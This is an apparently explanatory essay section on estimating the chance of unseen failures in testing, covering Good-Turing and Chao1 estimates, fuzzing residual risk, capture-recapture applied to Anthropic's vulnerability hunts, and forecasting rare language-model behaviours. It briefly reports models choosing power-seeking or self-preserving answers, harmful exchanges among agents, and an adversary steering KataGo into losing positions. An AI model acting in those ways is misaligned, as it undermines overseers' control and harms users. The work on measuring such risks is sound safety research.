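The rule of three works only if designers can reliably recognise failures. If they can't, they can instead sort runs by type of behaviour, for example by the order in which the robots grip, lift and stop. Suppose 14 types appeared exactly once in the 1,000 runs. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of runs, which here is 14/1,000, or 1.4 per cent.

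This works because the next run is in almost the same position as a run picked at random from the 1,000. The picked run has a chance of exactly 14/1,000 of showing a type found in none of the other 999, and the next run is compared with 1,000 runs instead of 999. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen once in n runs, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The average chance that the next run shows a new type is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which differs only in the exponent.

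Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks it on a simplified version of their problem. In 2,000 simulated messages, 802 keys appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new key was 40.1 per cent. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2 per cent used a new key.

The 1.4 per cent includes harmless new types, so it's a cautious estimate of the chance of a new type of failure. If the designers can recognise every failure and have seen none, the rule of three gives them a tighter figure, 0.3 per cent. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful when they can't recognise every failure. If the type records where the crate ends up, wedging it against a shelf counts as a new type even though the height sensor registers a successful lift. A failure still isn't counted if everything recorded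 about it matches an ordinary run.

### Counting species in software

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a testing program feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to the software under test. Each input corresponds to an animal in an ecological survey, and the path it takes through the code is its species. The table shows estimates from a test of libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

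| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses an estimate from ecology called Chao1. If f₁ species have appeared once and f₂ twice, the number still unseen is about f₁²/(2f₂). After 12 hours, this gives about 1,430 unseen paths in addition to the 4,944 already found. Testers also plant artificial faults in a program to evaluate its tests, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the same formula can estimate how many of those faults the tests could ever detect.

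The total is harder to estimate than the chance of finding something new. After one day, the fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths, and the formula estimated that just over 100 remained. By the end of a week it had found 5,392, almost 300 more than after one day. So the share found after one day was at most about 95 per cent, not the estimated 97.9 per cent.

The test found no crashes all week. Böhme stresses that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

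A single run can also reveal many new things. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The ordinary estimate divides this number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen once. There are three, so their estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs, the average error of their method was between 2 and 95 per cent of the ordinary estimate's error.

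Testers of multi-agent systems need the same correction. When one of ten robots carrying a beam drops its end, all ten may enter states they have never been in before. Counting this one surprising run as ten discoveries would make the next surprise look more likely than it is.

### When the tester adapts its search

The fuzzer in Böhme's example saves inputs that reached new code and makes further changes to them, much as MAP-Elites modifies the tests in its archive, instead of sampling at random. A specific error can therefore become easier to find as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for unguided testing are then much too low. An engineer who stopped testing when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk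 reached it.

One of their corrections, the Mean Local estimate, works out the chance of a discovery separately for each saved input and weights it by how often the search now picks that input. Suppose a search for crate failures has two saved tests. It has modified the first 900 times, and 2 types of behaviour appeared just once. It has modified the second only 20 times, and 4 types appeared just once. If it now picks the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the estimate is

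0.6 × 2/900 + 0.4 × 4/20 = 8.1 per cent

If no type appeared under both tests, pooling all 920 runs would give 6/920, or 0.65 per cent. The pooled figure is about 12 times lower because most of the runs come from a test that is unlikely to reveal new types.

The correction is rough in practice. In Lee and Böhme's experiments with guided fuzzing, the Mean Local estimate was on average about 70 times too high, and about 33 times too high after they also allowed for elements that appear together. Another correction, which counts only discoveries since the last saved input, was on average about 2,600 times too low. Overestimating wastes testing time, which is usually better than stopping too early, but none of these estimates is accurate enough to use as a failure rate.

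### What the overlap between two searches can show

Two separate searches allow a different estimate. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second sample. If half the fish in the second sample have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common, the estimated total is

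N ≈ n₁ n₂ / m

Anthropic's two vulnerability hunts provide figures for a rough illustration, although Anthropic didn't make this calculation. The swarm found 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the pre-assigned agents found, or 57 per cent. About half of the 266 vulnerabilities that the swarm found, or about 133, were in the core code that both hunts searched. If the swarm also found 57 per cent of all the vulnerabilities that could be found in that code, the total is 133 × 21/12, or about 233. Together, the hunts found about 133 + 21 − 12 = 142, which leaves about 91 that both missed.

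The overlap is so small that chance alone gives the estimate a 95 per cent range of roughly 170 to 390. The formula also assumes that the second search is equally likely to find a vulnerability whether or not the first search found it. This is doubtful because both searches used Claude Mythos Preview.

Suppose a program has 200 faults, 100 easy for a model to notice and 100 hard. Two searches with that model each find 90 of the easy faults and 10 of the hard ones. If chance alone determines which faults each search finds, the two share about 81 easy faults and 1 hard one. The estimate is then 100 × 100/82, or about 122, which is far below 200. Faults that the model can't recognise at all don't affect the estimate.

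Searches that concentrate on different parts of the code have the opposite effect. Suppose the same 200 faults are equally easy to notice but split evenly between two halves of the code. One search finds 80 in the first half and 20 in the second, while the other finds 20 in the first and 80 in the second. They share about 16 in each half, so the estimate is 100 × 100/32, or 312. Anthropic's hunts may have the same bias, because only the swarm could choose where to look. Using all 266 of the swarm's finds would make this error much worse, raising the estimate to 466.

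One of these biases raises the estimate of 233 and the other lowers it, both by unknown amounts. Anthropic reports that the swarm kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that many remained. If random search had found 57 per cent of a fixed set, the rate should have dropped by more than half. But the swarm could move to other code and build better tools, so the steady rate doesn't show how many remained in the core.

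### From a small test to a large deployment

A test usually records only whether a bad behaviour occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random response to the query shows the behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses or, if the behaviour is one specific response, calculate it from the model's word probabilities.

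Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, so the worst few account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the pattern, since it shows that the tails of many distributions take one of a few standard forms.

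Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

| Query | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worst in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 464 |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Each value of −ln Q is two thirds of the one above it. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful response, yet a deployment with 100,000 queries can expect to include one that produces a harmful response about once in 60 attempts. Even if each query is individually safe, the risk adds up, so a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

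Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted one bell-shaped curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

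Some of the forecasts must have been very far off. The average error over that wider range was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72 per cent of those same forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A forecast based on ten extreme values depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a system prompt would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst prompt. All these deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

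The method requires designers to name the behaviour first, so it can forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur but can't reveal a hidden one. To use it on a team of agents, designers would have to restart the same situation many times and record how often the team fails, which takes far more computation than asking one model a question.

### When the agents themselves change

All these estimates assume that the test and the later use draw on the same mixture of situations. That is reasonable for a fixed program with a stable set of users, but much less so for agents that keep learning, meet new partners or influence one another.

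Suppose the crate robots pass 1,000 runs with familiar partners, and later 5 per cent of their work is with partners unlike any in the tests. The tests don't limit the failure rate on that 5 per cent at all. The overall limit is therefore

0.95 × 0.3% + 5% = 5.3%

Another 100,000 failure-free runs with the old partners would lower this only to about 5 per cent, while 100 with the new partners would lower it to below 0.5 per cent.

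If the robots kept learning during the tests, the 0.3 per cent limit still applies to their average failure rate over the test period, but by the end they may fail more often than that average. If they began swinging the crate to save time after run 900, only the last 100 runs tested robots that swing the crate, and the limit for those robots is 3 per cent. Repairing a fault raises the same problem, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

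Influence between agents reduces the number of independent trials. If 1,000 agents work in ten groups and one agent's bad habit spreads to its whole group, the designers have ten independent trials, not 1,000. Larger groups can also fail in ways that smaller ones almost never do. Suppose any pair of agents has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a harmful exchange in each run. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, so there is a 96 per cent chance that 1,000 test runs would produce no harmful exchange. A group of 1,200, about the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident, contains 719,400 pairs and would have a 51 per cent chance of at least one harmful exchange in a single run.

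People who want to cause a failure deliberately change the mixture of inputs a system receives. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, but they didn't study such shifts. The adversary trained against KataGo steered it towards positions that almost never arose in ordinary games, so no estimate based on those games could have predicted the adversary's win rate.

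Even so, a failure that has occurred once is still possible until somebody removes its cause. The limit from a clean record also still holds for a frozen version of the team working in groups of the same size, with the same mixture of partners and tasks. Designers who know how that mixture will change can calculate a separate limit for each part of it, as with the new partners.

The Good-Turing estimate can also help detect a change in the mixture. In the 1,000 runs, 14 types were seen exactly once, so the next 1,000 should contain about 14 runs with new types, or fewer as fewer types remain unseen. If 60 such runs turn up, the mixture has probably changed, even if every run looks like a success. Jones and colleagues propose a similar check for language models, in which developers track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and update the forecast as it rises.

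### Measuring coverage of joint states

These estimates depend on what counts as a type. A list of what each agent has done can be very misleading for a team. If two robots have each visited all 40 positions in a room but always moved side by side, they may have covered only 2.5 per cent of their 1,600 joint positions.

Testers cannot cover every joint action of a larger team, but they can cover smaller combinations. Ten robots with three actions each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of actions. A few dozen well-chosen joint actions can include all 405 of these combinations. Covering every group of three robots means checking 3,240 combinations. This method is good for finding failures that depend on two or three robots, but it can miss a failure that requires all ten to act together.

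How testers describe a state matters as much as the size of the group. If they record every position to the nearest millimetre, all 1,000 runs will be different and the Good-Turing estimate will be 100 per cent however the robots behave. If they record only whether the crate arrived, the estimate will soon approach zero even though most behaviour has not been examined. A practical compromise is to record the features that could plausibly change the outcome, such as who holds which end, which messages have arrived and whether a person is nearby.

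Coverage is also different from the chance of a surprise. A trained team may do 99.9 per cent of its work in 1 per cent of its joint states, so coverage and the Good-Turing estimate can both be low. The other 99 per cent matter when a new partner or a blocked corridor pushes the team into them. Some will be impossible, like two robots in the same spot, and Liyanage and colleagues explain that no general method can decide which parts of a program are reachable. Testers can still try to create the missing combinations, for example by starting a run with both robots on the same side of the crate.
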